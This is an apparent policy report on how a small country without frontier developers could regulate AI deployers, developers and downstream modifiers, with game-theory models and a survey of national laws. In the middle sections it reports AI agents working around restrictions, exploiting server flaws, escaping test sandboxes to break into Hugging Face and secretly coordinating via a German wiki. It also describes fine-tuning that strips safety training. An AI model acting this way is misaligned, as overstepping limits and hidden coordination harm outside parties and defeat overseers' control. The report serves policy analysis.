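Neither case involved a frontier model. Robodebt depended on simple division, and the Dutch model scored forms. Halvia's tax office could repeat both failures with a frontier model or a spreadsheet, so the same duties would help whichever model it buys. For example, the office should test its method on taxpayers whose correct bills it already knows, and stop collecting a disputed debt until an official has looked at the appeal.

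In both countries the deployer was part of the state, and other parts of the state backed it. An order to allow appeals would have changed little for Dutch parents while the courts kept rejecting their appeals. If Halvia wants rules for its own tax office to work, it needs someone outside the finance ministry to enforce them.

### What every product inherits

Other risks arise when the developer trains the model. Pre-training can leave a model with knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Post-training largely determines how reliably the model refuses to share that knowledge and how easily a user can bypass its refusals. Training also affects what a model does under pressure, such as when it can't finish a task within the limits its users have set.

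Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of this last problem from the company's own tests and everyday work. In some, its Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, they submitted a sensitive form on a real website or used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, but a hospital that gives an agent (a system that takes actions by itself) access to its records could have the same problem.

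The hospital can limit these risks within its own systems by restricting the summary tool to patient records and keeping it off the internet, so that the model has few ways to do anything unexpected. That protects the hospital, but it barely reduces the danger that someone in Halvia gets help with a weapon. A person who wants that help will look for whichever model refuses least rather than use the summary tool. Only the model's developer can make the model itself harder to misuse, and every product built on the model then benefits.

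### What a hospital can test

A hospital knows its patients and its paperwork better than any developer, so it is the right place to test how the tool handles Halvian abbreviations, drug names and handwriting. The number of drafts it can check limits what it will learn. If a fault occurs with probability $p$ in each draft, the chance of seeing no fault in $n$ drafts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest fault rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test comes from

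$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose doctors compare 3,000 drafts with the full records and find that none leaves out an allergy. The true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. Halvia's hospitals produce 400,000 summaries a year, so as many as 400 of them could still omit an allergy. To bring that limit down to four a year, the doctors would have to check 300,000 drafts, three-quarters of a year's output, without finding an omission. The formula holds only if the model stays the same, so the count has to start again whenever the American developer updates it.

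A hospital's test can therefore find common faults but not rare ones. Developers also struggle to find rare faults, although they have far more data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, but that search missed a set of records that included the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. They found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. Most of the 481 million records showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate. A hospital has no such archive and would be very unlikely to find behaviour this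 rare.

The hospital also can't see how the developer trained the model, how the model behaves without its safeguards, or what has gone wrong for other customers. The banks can do a little better. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that someone who holds a model's weights may be better placed to find and reduce risks than someone who uses the model over the internet. But the weights don't include a record of the training data or the developer's tests.

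A contract can fill some of these gaps. The hospital could ask for safety test results, notice before the model changes, prompt reports of faults that other customers find, and a promise that the old version will remain available for some months while doctors test the new one. But its contract is with the Halvian software firm, which can pass on only what the American developer has agreed to give it. In Europe, as Williams and colleagues note, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to certain users. Without such a law, a Halvian firm has to bargain for it.

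If the health authority negotiated one contract for every hospital, the developer would have more to lose by refusing. Even a good contract mostly gives hospitals information, time and perhaps compensation. A fault found by one hospital in a small country is unlikely to make the developer retrain its model. Whether pressure on deployers makes developers spend more on safety depends on how the two share the costs.

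### Should firms that modify models have their own duties?

Halvia's software firm and its banks are intermediaries between the developer and the people who use its model. Williams and colleagues call any organisation that modifies someone else's model a downstream developer. Modification includes fine-tuning the model and building software around it that changes what it can do. The software firm and the banks would both count, but the hospital would not, because it uses the summary tool without modifying it.

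The main reason to regulate these firms is that their changes can undo the original developer's safety work. Researchers have cheaply removed the safety training of open models while keeping most of their abilities. Others used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, with training data that got past the checks. Ordinary, harmless training data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which is more worrying for Halvia's banks. A bank that fine-tunes its model on customer complaints could make it less safe without intending to or noticing.

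Modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research that measured such improvements by how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to achieve the same gain. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A law that puts strict duties on models above a certain capability level could therefore miss a weaker model that someone has improved.

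These experiments show that modifying a model can weaken its safeguards. But the models they used are now old, so Halvia can't tell from them how easily modification would weaken the safeguards of the models its firms use today.

One argument against regulating those who adapt AI models is that there are so many of them. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. A Microsoft service that lets customers adapt OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Those adapting models range from individuals to multinationals, so a single set of duties would suit few of them and would cost small firms the most. Many can't see enough of the underlying model to know whether they have damaged it. They also do useful work,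 including adapting models to jobs the original developer doesn't understand and finding safety problems.

There is also little direct evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification caused concrete damage, though they suggest this may be because such a link is hard to prove.

A government could instead require the original developer to limit what others can do to its model. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but developers can't foresee every modification and might respond by forbidding useful ones. If their safeguards failed, the regulator might also have no power over the firm that made the change. A government could also add no new duties, and either clarify when a firm that modifies a model must pay for the damage or publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues favour guidance now, and some requirements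 on original developers once those developers are regulated. They would impose direct duties on downstream developers only if those firms could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

That order makes sense for the European Union and the United Kingdom, which the article is about, because it assumes that the government will regulate the original developers, which Halvia may be unable to do. Halvia's software firm and banks have offices in the capital, while the American and Chinese developers do not, so the firms that modify models are the highest point in the supply chain that Halvian inspectors can easily visit.

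A narrow duty to test for weakened safeguards would avoid most of the objections. A bank would give its model the same set of dangerous or improper requests before and after fine-tuning and compare how often it refused. This requires no knowledge of the original training, and even a small firm with access only over the internet could do it. The test would catch an honest mistake, but it would not stop a criminal who removes a model's safeguards on purpose and who may not be in Halvia.

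### Attacks on organisations that use no AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. The attackers combine software that security professionals built for authorised testing with cheap open models, or with commercial models that they access through illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) explains how organisations can defend themselves.

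The NCSC found that these attackers use no new weaknesses, and it says the tools give them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. But an automated attacker works faster, searches everything and costs little to run. For now it is also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier. The NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

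*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November, when the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, software companies were already finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them. AI also helps defenders, because companies can find and repair flaws sooner, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it. A Halvian port authority that puts off its updates for six months is easier to attack than it was a year ago, whether or not it uses AI.

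Reports to Japan's privacy regulator suggest how fast the number of attacks can rise. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives 166 reports in April and 303 in September that unauthorised access may have exposed personal data. In the first 16 days of October the regulator received 830, or about 52 a day compared with 10 a day in September. It received 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The number of people affected between April and mid-October was about 260 million, twice Japan's population, because many people were counted more than once.

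The regulator's table doesn't mention AI, and on its own it shows only that Japan had a very high number of reports in October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. A company and its contractor may both report the same incident, so one attack on a widely used supplier could produce many reports. But the table leaves out reports that go through other authorities, including those from banks and telecoms firms. The rise is real, but the table can't show how much of it AI caused.

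Japan is also a useful test of whether AI use predicts this danger, because far fewer people use AI there than in France. Attackers look for badly maintained systems connected to the internet, and a country can have many of those while using little AI.

A rule for AI deployers would miss most of the potential victims, since a restaurant chain or a university can lose its customers' or students' data without using any AI itself. General security law can cover these organisations by requiring them to update software promptly and control passwords and access keys properly. A developer that runs its model in its own data centres can also close the accounts of attackers and resellers, but this does not work for an open model that an attacker has already downloaded. Countries can share warnings about attacks too. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier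 cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

### Accidents while developers test their models

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on some of its most advanced models had escaped from a controlled environment during a security test. The agent reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to meet the goal of the test, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). Hugging Face had not asked for the agent or agreed to the test.

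An earlier accident involved a country without a frontier developer. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German programming wiki in May and June 2026. The agents appear to have used the site to coordinate with each other, and nobody noticed until late August. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after weeks of silence. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused training again in September because agents had escaped again, despite security upgrades after the Hugging Face break-in.

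The wiki's operators had not deployed anything, so no duty on German deployers would have helped them. OpenAI could have prevented the accident by containing its agents, and the operators could perhaps have limited it by watching for a sudden flood of edits.

A configuration error caused Anthropic's four incidents by connecting tests to the open internet. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. As is usual for such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to the versions it releases. A country could therefore suffer harm from a version of a model that its own organisations will never use, and approving the public version would not prevent this.

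Government testers can cause accidents too. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did for these tests but no longer does. If Halvia opened an institute to examine foreign models before hospitals could buy them, the institute would first have to learn to contain those models.

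Japanese organisations reported hundreds of breaches in two weeks, far more than the number of known accidents, so attacks by people probably deserve more of Halvia's attention for now. But the wiki incident went unnoticed for about two months, so there may be others nobody has found, and only some countries legally require such incidents to be reported. Some local precautions work against both dangers. One of the flaws that Claude used without permission was basic, and fixing such flaws protects an organisation from runaway agents as well as criminals.

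The table lists these risks with the parties that can reduce them.

| Risk | Who can reduce it | Does deployment exposure predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions about individuals, as in Robodebt | The deployer, with courts and legislators that allow real appeals | Partly. It depends on how a particular service uses software, which need not be advanced |
| Common errors, such as a summary that leaves out an allergy | The deployer by checking, the application developer by design, the model's developer in training | Yes, if the government counts service by service |
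| Rare failures under pressure, such as an agent that works around a restriction | Mainly the model's developer; the deployer can limit what the agent has access to | Partly. It rises with the number of services that let agents act alone |
| Safeguards weakened by fine-tuning | Whoever modifies the model; the original developer can restrict some changes | Partly, for honest mistakes by local firms; no, for deliberate removal abroad |
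| Dangerous knowledge and weak resistance to misuse | The model's developer | No |
| Cyberattacks by people using AI abroad | Every organisation with systems online; the developer, if it hosts the model | No. The number and condition of connected systems matter more |
| Accidents during testing | The developer and any outside or government tester; possible victims can fix basic flaws | No |

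## Can regulating only the deployer make AI less safe?

Halvia's health authority can easily give orders to the software firm that built the discharge-summary tool, but not to the American developer. If the authority gives orders only to the firm, the developer might respond by doing less to make its AI safe.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They find that a weak safety rule for the downstream company alone can leave the final product less safe than no rule at all.

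The downstream company in their game is an application developer, like the Halvian software firm or the tax office. The game does not include buyers of finished tools, such as a hospital.

### How the game works

The regulator moves first, announcing a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the application developer or both. The developer then trains a model to a safety level $\beta_0$ and pays for that work. The application developer starts from $\beta_0$, raises the product to $\beta_1$ and pays for the increase. The product goes on sale and the two companies share the revenue. Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

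In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to safety, and the payoffs of the developer (G) and the application developer (D) are:

$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\, r \beta_1 - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

Here $r$ is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, $\delta$ is the developer's share of it, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ determine how much safety costs each company. The costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

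Without rules, the application developer keeps improving the product until the next improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. It therefore adds the same amount of safety whatever level it starts from. The developer can predict this, and makes the same kind of calculation for its own investment:

$$\beta_0 = \frac{\delta r}{2c_0} \qquad\qquad \beta_1 = \beta_0 + \frac{(1-\delta)\,r}{2c_1}$$

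If $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. Each earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

### A floor of 0.40

Now the regulator orders the application developer to bring its finished product up to a safety level of at least 0.40, below the 0.50 it already reaches. If the developer then spends nothing on safety, the application developer has to bring the product from 0 to 0.40 by itself. The developer collects half of 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. So it spends nothing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The application developer's costs rise to 0.16 and its profit falls to 0.04, which is still better than walking away.

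Without the floor, the developer couldn't profit from doing this, because the application developer would add only its usual 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125.

By spending nothing, the developer saves 0.0625 and loses half the revenue the missing safety would have earned. The saving exceeds the loss when the floor is above 0.375, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A lower floor changes nothing. A floor of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety, because it requires at least as much as the companies would have provided without the law.

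| Rules | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Application developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.40 on the application developer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.80 on the application developer | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.50 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.50 on the developer and 1 on the application developer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

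A strict floor on the application developer alone raises safety, as the 0.80 case shows. But the model developer contributes only enough to stop the application developer from withdrawing, and keeps all the profit. If the floor is above 2, both companies withdraw and the product disappears.

### Why some floor always backfires

Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as the developer and the deployer both receive some of the revenue, there is always a safety floor below the unregulated level of safety that makes AI less safe. If the regulator sets the floor just below the unregulated level, the developer loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, and it saves a substantial part of its safety costs. The deployer was making a profit before the rule, so it can take over some of the developer's work and still prefer to stay in the market.

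The range of floors that make AI less safe depends on how the companies split the revenue. It runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer takes 20%, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if the developer takes 80%.

Renegotiation can shrink the range of floors that backfire. Suppose that after the regulator announces the 0.40 floor, the companies agree on a new revenue split that maximises their joint profit. With a 38% share, the developer earns 0.154 by investing as it would without rules and 0.152 by investing nothing, so it keeps investing and the floor no longer backfires. Floors closer to 0.50 still reduce safety. In the paper's own example, which allows such bargaining, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, and the developer gets 88% of the revenue and all the profit.

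The proof assumes quadratic costs, though Laufer and colleagues expect it to work for costs that rise more steeply too. In a revised version, they let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Whenever costs are quadratic and the companies would invest in both without rules, there is at least one floor that backfires. A floor on the developer alone never backfires.

A floor can also become weak without anyone changing it. If the cost of safety halves for both companies, the unregulated level in the example rises from 0.50 to 1. A floor of 0.80 on the application developer, which used to raise safety, now gives the developer a reason to stop investing, and the product's safety stays at 0.80. A regulator that writes a fixed number into law would have to raise it as the technology improves.

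### Why floors on both companies work better

Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. If the developer voluntarily raised its level of safety work to 0.50, the application developer would still add only 0.25, and the developer's payoff would fall to 0.125.

A floor of 0.50 on the developer and 1 on the application developer solves this problem. Each company adds 0.50, safety reaches 1, and each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Each can invest profitably because the law guarantees that the other will invest too. Laufer and colleagues show that some pair of slightly higher floors benefits both companies however they split the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. This might explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

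Laufer compares the problem to food safety in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. If restaurants alone had to inspect ingredients, large suppliers could relax their own checks. But Halvia is like a country that imports all its ingredients and can't easily inspect the suppliers.

### When the country is a small customer

Laufer and colleagues don't model countries, so what follows is an inference from their formulas. The developer they describe sells in one market and adjusts its AI model to that market's rules, but the American developer sells the same model almost everywhere.

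Suppose the developer's revenue comes from 500 equal markets, including Halvia. Each market has the numbers used above, and the developer's training costs are large enough that it still chooses a safety level of 0.25 when no country has rules. If only Halvia imposes the 0.40 floor, the developer could exploit it only by making the model less safe in the other 499 markets, where it would lose revenue. So the developer stays at 0.25, the Halvian firm adds its usual 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. The developer would cut its investment only if countries providing more than 80% of its revenue adopted the floor.

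Halvia cannot cause a backfire because it has almost no influence on the developer. If it raises the floor to 0.80, the Halvian product must meet that floor whatever the developer does, so the developer no longer gains Halvian sales by making the model safer. The developer's safety level falls only from 0.25 to 0.2495. A duty on Halvian firms therefore has almost no effect on the model's safety in either direction.

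Halvia could end up with less safe AI if a large foreign market regulated only application developers. If countries with a quarter of the developer's revenue imposed the 0.80 floor on application developers alone, the developer's level would fall to 0.1875, and the safety of products in countries without any rules would fall from 0.50 to about 0.44.

Good foreign rules help Halvia in the same way. With the developer at 0.25, a Halvian firm pays (0.80 − 0.25)² = 0.3025 to meet a floor of 0.80, which takes most of its 0.40 in revenue. If a foreign law made the developer reach 0.50, the firm would pay only (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09, and the strictest floor it could meet without a loss would rise from about 0.93 to 1.31. Good foreign rules therefore make strict local rules cheaper to meet. They also make Halvian floors of 0.75 or below pointless, because the firm would now reach 0.75 without one.

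These results assume that the developer sells Halvia the same model as everyone else and doesn't leave the market.

### When the local firm can't add much safety

The application developer in the game can always buy more safety, but many real ones have few ways to do so. If safety costs the Halvian firm four times as much, so that $c_1$ is 4, and the model developer's safety stays at 0.25, meeting a floor of 0.80 costs the firm 1.21. The firm would earn only 0.40, so it quits. It would also quit under any other floor above 0.50, so such a floor works as a ban. If foreign rules raise the model developer's safety to 0.50, meeting the 0.80 floor costs the firm 0.36. It keeps 0.04, and the product survives.

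A firm could face such costs for several reasons. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that might reproduce sensitive data from its training. A change to the model prevents this more reliably than separate safeguards in every product built on it. Laufer also notes that an application developer can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. The revised paper acknowledges that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but the application developer in the game never makes the product less safe.

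A hospital can check an AI tool's drafts but can't change the tool, so a minimum safety standard for hospitals would have little effect unless they could pass the duty on to their suppliers.

### One number and perfect inspectors

Laufer and colleagues represent safety with a single number, but a real tool could be good at copying allergies and poor at protecting patient records. Halvia's inspectors can count missing allergies fairly easily, so a developer that wanted to save money would probably cut work that they can't check. A minimum safety standard for the software firm would also do almost nothing about risks such as a model's knowledge of weapons.

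The game also assumes that no company can sell a product below the floor. Under the 0.40 floor, a developer that expects the application developer to obey will invest nothing. The application developer would then earn 0.04 by complying, or 0.0625 by ignoring the rule and adding only 0.25 of safety, so it will break the law unless the expected fine is more than 0.0225. If it does, safety falls to 0.25, half the level without any rule. This can't happen if the developer knows that nobody enforces the floor, because it would have no reason to cut its investment.

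So the worst outcome in this example comes from a rule that looks enforceable abroad but isn't. A small country's rule is unlikely to mislead a global developer this way, because the developer would hardly adjust its model to comply.

### A rival model finds no backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the firm that runs it pays for the damage. The developer and the firms can all reduce mistakes by collecting data for safety training.

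Each firm in this model has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. If the target is 100 units of data and the developer supplies the equivalent of 30, the firm collects the other 70. A required minimum of 80 changes nothing, because the firms would reach 100 anyway. A minimum of 120 makes the firms do more, and Tsoy proves that it never makes the developer do less. The developer's work saves its customers money, and the developer can recover part of that saving through higher fees.

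Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simple cost formula in Laufer and colleagues' game and to its lack of competition and bargaining over fees. The two models also differ in what happens when the developer cuts back. The application developer in Laufer's game adds the same 0.25 whether the model is good or bad, while the firms in Tsoy's model fill the gap completely. The Halvian software firm would probably fill part of it. It would fix missing allergies if hospitals complained about them, but it couldn't make up for a weakness it didn't know about.

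Tsoy's results still support some of the concerns about regulating only application developers. The AI developer may invest too little in safety because the firms using its AI don't pay it for the full benefit. Very strict floors can make firms stop using AI. The AI developer's investment rises with the number of firms it serves and sometimes with the size of the market, which fits the inference that one small country makes little difference. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and like Laufer's it assumes perfect enforcement.

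Encouraging competition among local firms isn't a reliable substitute for safety rules. In Tsoy's model, competition generally makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, though it also reduces the profits that pay for the investment. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study the quality of AI products rather than their safety. They find that price competition can give firms less reason to fine-tune their models, which lowers quality.

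Neither Laufer nor Tsoy tests these predictions on a real law. Laufer and colleagues chose a formal model because they considered it impractical to try every possible rule and measure the results. So Halvia can use the models to see how a rule might go wrong, but not to estimate how likely that is or to choose a floor.

### What liability changes

No one in Laufer's game pays for the harm that an unsafe product causes. If the developer had to pay 0.25 for each unit by which the product's safety fell below 1, it would invest 0.375 and the product's safety would reach 0.625 without any floor. The 0.40 floor would no longer backfire, but floors between about 0.44 and 0.625 still would.

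Real liability law lies between this case and the original game. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that product liability can make every company in the chain of sale liable to an injured person, and the companies then sort out who pays. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to the makers of defective software and components. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that it is still difficult to hold the developer of a defective model liable under product liability law. It cites the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents to warn that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will do too little to prevent it.

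Moving liability from one company to another may not make AI safer. In Tsoy's model, if the law shifts part of the application developer's existing liability to the model developer, the model developer raises its fees to match, and safety stays the same. New liability does change safety in the model. Companies invest more in safety if they can prevent most of the accidents they pay for. If they can't, the liability mainly reduces their profits, so they invest less.

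As with safety floors, a Halvian court ruling would affect too little of the American developer's revenue to change how it trains its model. A similar ruling in a large market could make the model safer for Halvians too.

Halvia has much more influence over its hospitals, whose main contribution to safety is checking the drafts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows why they might check too little. Each organisation pays the whole cost of its checks but only part of the cost of its mistakes, and other organisations share the benefit of what it learns. As its share of the cost of mistakes approaches zero, the amount of checking it does also approaches zero.

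Making hospitals liable for errors would help only if it led them to check more. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares liability for developers with liability for operators, the organisations that run AI systems. It finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it makes operators monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves. If Halvia's doctors have no time to read the full records, fining their hospital for a missed allergy mostly adds to its costs.

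Courts also need evidence of who made the mistake. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, finds that the best liability rule for medical AI ranges from no liability to strict liability, depending on what the case records can show. Developers of medical AI can design those records as well as the advice, so they can influence who gets the blame. Halvia's health authority could limit this influence by deciding what the summary tool must record, such as the original notes, the draft and any changes the doctor made.

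## What have countries without frontier developers put into law?

Governments in Halvia's position have written a great deal about general-purpose AI, but few of their rules are binding, and almost none of the binding ones apply to the companies that train the models. The fullest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions. Only 85 of those provisions (22%) are in binding law that is in force.

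### How the researchers counted

The twenty jurisdictions are the European Union and nineteen others, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each one's statutes and the websites of its ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere. They read the original texts, not summaries or news reports. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a narrower class such as generative AI, or if it contained duties aimed at risks specific to such models.

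The researchers looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess serious risks, ways of testing a model or checking claims about it, prohibitions with ways of detecting breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. They made one record for each section of a document containing any of these, noting who owes the duty, how firmly it is worded and what happens to someone who ignores it.

Suppose Halvia's banking supervisor publishes a circular that defines generative AI. Section 4 requires banks to test chatbots before launch, and section 7 forbids chatbots to pose as human advisers. The researchers count these as two provisions, both addressed to deployers. If they search Halvia's other rules, ask a local expert, and still find no duty to report incidents, they record a confirmed absence. This distinguishes Halvia from countries that nobody has examined.

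Ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. The researchers also record 205 confirmed absences across four kinds of provision, but this total is hard to interpret. Incident reporting alone accounts for 78 absences, far more than the number of jurisdictions, so the researchers probably recorded many of them document by document.

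The other counts also need care, because a long law with many sections produces more records than a short law with the same effect. The researchers left out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish the rules. They also left out ordinary laws that apply to AI without being aimed at it, so a country with no provisions in the data could still punish a bank for discriminating against borrowers. The four categories come largely from the EU's AI Act and other international texts, which helps explain why EU law covers them best. The study is a working paper, and the team relied partly on AI translation for texts in Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and German. They checked the translations by translating them back and consulting experts.

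### Few binding rules, and fewer for developers

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions in force | Whom or what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Developers of general-purpose models, among others |
| Brazil | 18 | Courts, election material, criminal offences |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online services, criminal offences |
| South Korea | 8 | Companies that develop or provide AI |
| Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and a Dubai free zone | 21 in total | Various, such as online platforms in India |
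| Ten others | 0 | |

France and Germany are among the ten only because their binding rules come from the EU. The other eight are Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE's only binding provisions apply in a Dubai financial district with its own laws.

The EU and Brazil together account for more than half of the 85 binding provisions, but this depends on a doubtful classification. Ten of Brazil's provisions appear to come from a resolution on the use of AI in the courts, which Schwab and colleagues count as binding but label as soft law in their list of sources. If the label is right, Brazil has about eight binding provisions, and it and the EU together account for 34 of 75, less than half.

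Most prohibitions concern what people do with AI. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Legislators found use prohibitions easier to write because older laws on fraud, elections or child protection already covered similar conduct and had someone to enforce them.

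Only one of the 127 concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks, although secret defence rules might. Even a careful deployer, such as a hospital, can do nothing about a model's knowledge of weapons, so the gap is largest where regulating deployers helps least. Strict wording doesn't fill the gap, because 27 of the 39 absolute bans include no way of detecting a breach.

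Testing rules have the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions about testing models or verifying claims, but only six are binding, and only four of those require anyone to test or check anything. In 90 of the 136, the organisation checks its own model or system. The study is inconsistent about Korea, since its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty for developers to test their models, while its detailed count includes Article 30 of Korea's AI law.

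Incident reporting has the fewest provisions of any area, at 27. Nine of them concern developers, and only three of those are binding and in force, all in EU law. On 30 July 2026, no government in the sample outside the EU had a binding rule in force that required developers to report serious incidents to it. If the American developer discovered that its model was dropping allergies from summaries in one of these countries, it could fix the fault without telling the government.

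Only three of the 27 provisions impose a duty with both a deadline and a penalty. Two are European, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI. India deliberately left penalties out of two proposals because it wanted organisations to report faults without fear of punishment.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea is the only country in the sample that has written binding duties for developers of general-purpose models on its own initiative. Its AI Basic Act and the decree that supplies the details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the decree gives legal force to applying the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market.

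Most countries describe in words which models their rules cover. Only the EU and Korea also use a number, the total computing operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its model is an exception.

Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and to be covered a model must also use the most advanced technology and risk a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights. The developer of a model that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

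| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
| Effect of passing the number | The law presumes systemic risk | The model meets one of three conditions |
| Other conditions | None, but the developer can rebut the presumption | Most advanced technology; risk of broad and serious harm |
| A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations | Extra duties unless the developer rebuts the presumption | No duties under this part of the law |

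A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the Korean one in about 116. The burden of proof probably differs too. In Europe a developer above the threshold has to make a case for being exempt from the duties, while in Korea the ministry would have to be satisfied that all three conditions were met before it could enforce them.

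According to Asia Business Daily, no model anywhere had reached 10^26 operations when Korea was preparing the decree in September 2025. Schwab and colleagues now use the same number to define frontier developers, so the law should reach some of the strongest models if they meet the other two conditions.

The ministry's draft notice on compliance would count the computation used in later fine-tuning toward the total, except computation that did little to improve the model. In comments on the draft, BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that a company whose fine-tuning takes a model over the threshold would have to meet the duties for the whole model. It says the company would have to assess risks from training it never saw, while the original developer would have no duties.

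If a developer trains a model with 9.95 × 10^25 operations and a Korean firm adds another 0.05 × 10^25, the total reaches exactly 10^26 and the firm becomes responsible. The objection is fair, but the case should be rare. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% as much compute as the original training, so a typical firm could bring a model to the threshold only if it was already within about 1% of it.

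### A reporting duty that Korea had not finished writing

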